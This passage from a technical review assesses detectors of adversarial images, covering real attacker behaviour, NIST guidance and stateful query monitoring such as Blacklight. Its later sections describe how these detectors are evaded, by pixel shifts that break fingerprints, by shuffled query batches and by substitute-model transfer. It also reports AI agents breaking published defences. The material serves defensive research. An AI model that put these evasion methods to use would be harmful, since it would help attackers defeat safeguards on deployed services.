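| Tramèr | Within ε of a clean image | Unlimited | One image at a time |
| Gluch and Goldwasser | Any | Polynomial time | One input or a batch, plus fresh labelled data |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Unlimited | The whole test set, without labels |

The guarantee requires far more data than image classification usually offers. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10-sized images, d is 3,073. With 60,000 training images, the formula bounds the error rate at about 130%, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 5% would take roughly 66 million labelled images and as many test images, and neural networks would need even more because they are far more flexible than linear classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general, because for some families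 of classifiers the error can shrink no faster than √(d/n). A service that has to classify each image immediately could use such a method only afterwards, for example by running it every night on the day's images.

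## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

The experiments disagree mainly because they assume different attackers. To decide which results matter, a defender needs to know who is sending the images.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that most attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial inputs. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar where attendees from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

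They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to find phishing websites, which imitate a real company's pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers collected 100 that evaded the detector deliberately. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the case in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used an optimisation-based attack. (NIST puts the number of uncertain pages at 4,600, perhaps because it counts only those that turned out to be phishing.)

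*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion. The researchers manually reviewed 6,000 detection failures and found that an attacker can defeat a detector that identifies brands by their logos just by leaving the logo out.

NIST's other example is face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many of them by people fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. They wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

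Hardly any of this involves an adversarial image in the sense used so far, so the detectors described earlier would mostly test for the wrong features. Corbino's score rises with roughness, so blurring a picture, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike, would make it seem less suspicious than the original.

### Why the missing gradient attacks prove little

The experts at the phishing company saw only the pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attack had made the detector confidently label a phishing page harmless, the experts would never have seen that page, and PGD tends to produce such confident errors. The incident database has a similar gap, since it contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

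The sample is also small. If none of 100 evasive pages came from an optimisation-based attack, the true share among such pages could still be about 3%. Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer on the slide, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later work adds little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network break-ins rather than adversarial images, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but its source is an earlier paper by Apruzzese.

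Researchers have evaded many commercial products. NIST lists several cases from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including one in which researchers got past Proofpoint's email filter by training a copy of its model and studying the copy. NIST adds that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from the same catalogue and objects that it is often unclear who would actually want to carry out such an attack. The cases show that products in daily use can fail, but not how often criminals exploit the failures.

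### The case for an imperfect detector

If most attackers know neither the classifier nor the detector, results against fixed attacks are closer to practice than results against adaptive ones. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore argue that a defence can be worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, so a defence helps if it makes that method harder. Someone who runs standard PGD code without adapting it would probably fail against Roth and colleagues' noise test, although an informed attacker can evade the test completely.

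A detector can also serve as an alarm. NIST points out that a defender who knows a model is under attack has a chance to respond before the attack does harm. The detector doesn't have to catch every adversarial image to raise the alarm, as long as the attacker sends several.

Other parts of a system can also make up for a detector's weaknesses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which several layers each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. The system uses deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, a spammer gets little feedback for improving an attack, and the attack has to pass every layer.

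The argument about attackers' effort also weakens the case for these detectors. Screening for fine perturbations makes that method harder to use, but an attacker who already succeeds by cropping a logo has no extra work to do.

No one has good figures for these costs either. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. Most attack papers count queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

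### What attackers can do without inside knowledge

In Carlini and Wagner's transfer tests, keeping a detector secret gave it little protection. Attacks on real services may still be harder than the literature suggests. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tests them on commercial cloud image services. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective on these services, and the paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. This is good news for defenders, but the evidence concerns classifiers and doesn't support adding a detector.

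False alarms are the more immediate problem. The detector in the earlier base-rate example wrongly rejected about 50,000 clean pictures in a million, more than five times the number of uncertain pages the phishing company had to check in a month. A service that gets a million pictures a month would need a much larger team than the phishing company's, and that team would spend nearly all its time checking innocent customers' pictures.

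Designing an adaptive attack used to take a specialist, but AI agents can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents together broke 37% of a set of published defences against adversarial examples, working with the original research code. That result is from mid-2025, so current agents probably do better. Defenders who rely on attackers lacking the skill can expect less protection over time.

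### NIST's position on detection

NIST regards detection as no easier than building a classifier that resists attack, citing Tramèr's theorem and the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed. It lists adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing as approaches that have proved resilient, but not detection. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label, with a proof that small changes to the picture cannot alter that label.

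NIST overstates Tramèr's theorem when it calls detection "equivalent to robust classification", without mentioning that the construction halves the perturbation budget and may need an infeasible amount of computation. The record of defeated detectors still justifies NIST's caution, even without the theorem.

NIST asks researchers to test every new defence against strong adaptive attacks, although the real attackers it describes used wigs and cropped pictures. Tests still have to cover attackers who may turn up later, and attacks that work tend to spread. But a company deciding what to fix first would do well to start with the simple methods that real attackers have already used.

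### Software for deployment

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that IBM started, includes several ready-made detectors. One module trains a network on the pixels and another trains one on the activations of a chosen layer, much like the 2017 designs of Gong and Metzen, respectively. A third searches for groups of activations that are unusual in combination. The library also contains the standard attacks, so a deployer can generate training images and test the detectors.

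There appears to be no published detection rate or false-positive rate for a screening detector in a running service. Proposals for practical settings don't supply these figures either. For example, *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) proposes a detector for robots but tests it only on image collections, and it reports how badly attacks damage the vision system without giving a clear detection rate. A deployer would have to measure the false-positive rate on the service's own images. The detection rate is harder to measure because hardly anyone has observed real attacks, so nobody can supply a representative sample of them.

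### Watching a series of queries

Attackers who can't compute gradients often work by trial and error. They send a picture, look at the answer, change the picture slightly and send it again. Each picture may look harmless, but a long series of near-copies is suspicious, so some systems record past queries. Researchers call this stateful detection.

Blacklight, a well-known detector, rounds pixel values coarsely and cuts each image into short runs of values. It stores fingerprints of some of these runs and flags a query if too many of them match those of earlier queries. Because it compares queries from all accounts, an attacker can't avoid detection by opening new ones. But it also flags successive stills from a security camera, because they are near-copies of each other.

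Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check. Once their system has found a group of similar queries, it takes the label of the first picture and follows the probability that the classifier gives to this label from query to query. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so the probability should drift. Among harmless pictures it should vary without a pattern. The Ljung–Box test measures the difference:

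Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, ρₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart, and the sum covers several values of k. The system runs the test once it has at least 15 similar queries, and flags the group if Q is larger than chance would plausibly produce (a p-value below 0.025).

Lee and colleagues tested this on series of 50 queries from five attacks and on three kinds of harmless series. The table gives the number of series flagged out of 100 on ImageNet. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen for the highest overall accuracy.

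| Series | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The new system had the same perfect score on CIFAR-10. In a separate test that mixed attack queries with harmless ones, it detected an attack after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Without a defence, two of the attacks need between 20,000 and 35,000 queries to produce an adversarial image, so the service could block them long before they succeeded. The system needs only about five milliseconds of computation per query.

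The mixed stream also produced false alarms on ImageNet, at a reported rate of 6%. Lee and colleagues define this rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it isn't comparable to the false-positive rates of other detectors. They also shuffled the camera stills, which removes any trend over time and makes the second check easier to pass. The successive stills in the table are a fairer test, but a scene that changes steadily, such as a street at dusk, might look like an attack.

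They also tested an adaptive attack called OARS, which first probes the detector to measure how much noise makes two queries look unrelated. With 20 pictures from each dataset and up to 50,000 queries per picture, it never succeeded against the first stage of the new system. On ImageNet, the comparison with Blacklight is informative because OARS succeeded against Blacklight for 35% of the pictures with one underlying attack and 55% with the other. On CIFAR-10 it failed against Blacklight too, which suggests that the attack was too weak on those small pictures to distinguish a good detector from a poor one. Twenty failures in 20 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

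No one has yet tested the second stage against an attack designed to evade it. Many attacks try a batch of random changes before deciding on the next step, and an attacker could send each batch in random order, or mix in decoys, to hide the drift. One reason to expect such attempts is that Lee and colleagues themselves evaded Blacklight by shifting a single pixel in every run by one rounding step, so that the fingerprints no longer matched.

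Neither USAD nor a record of queries offers much protection against an attacker who perfects an image on a substitute classifier and sends only the finished version.
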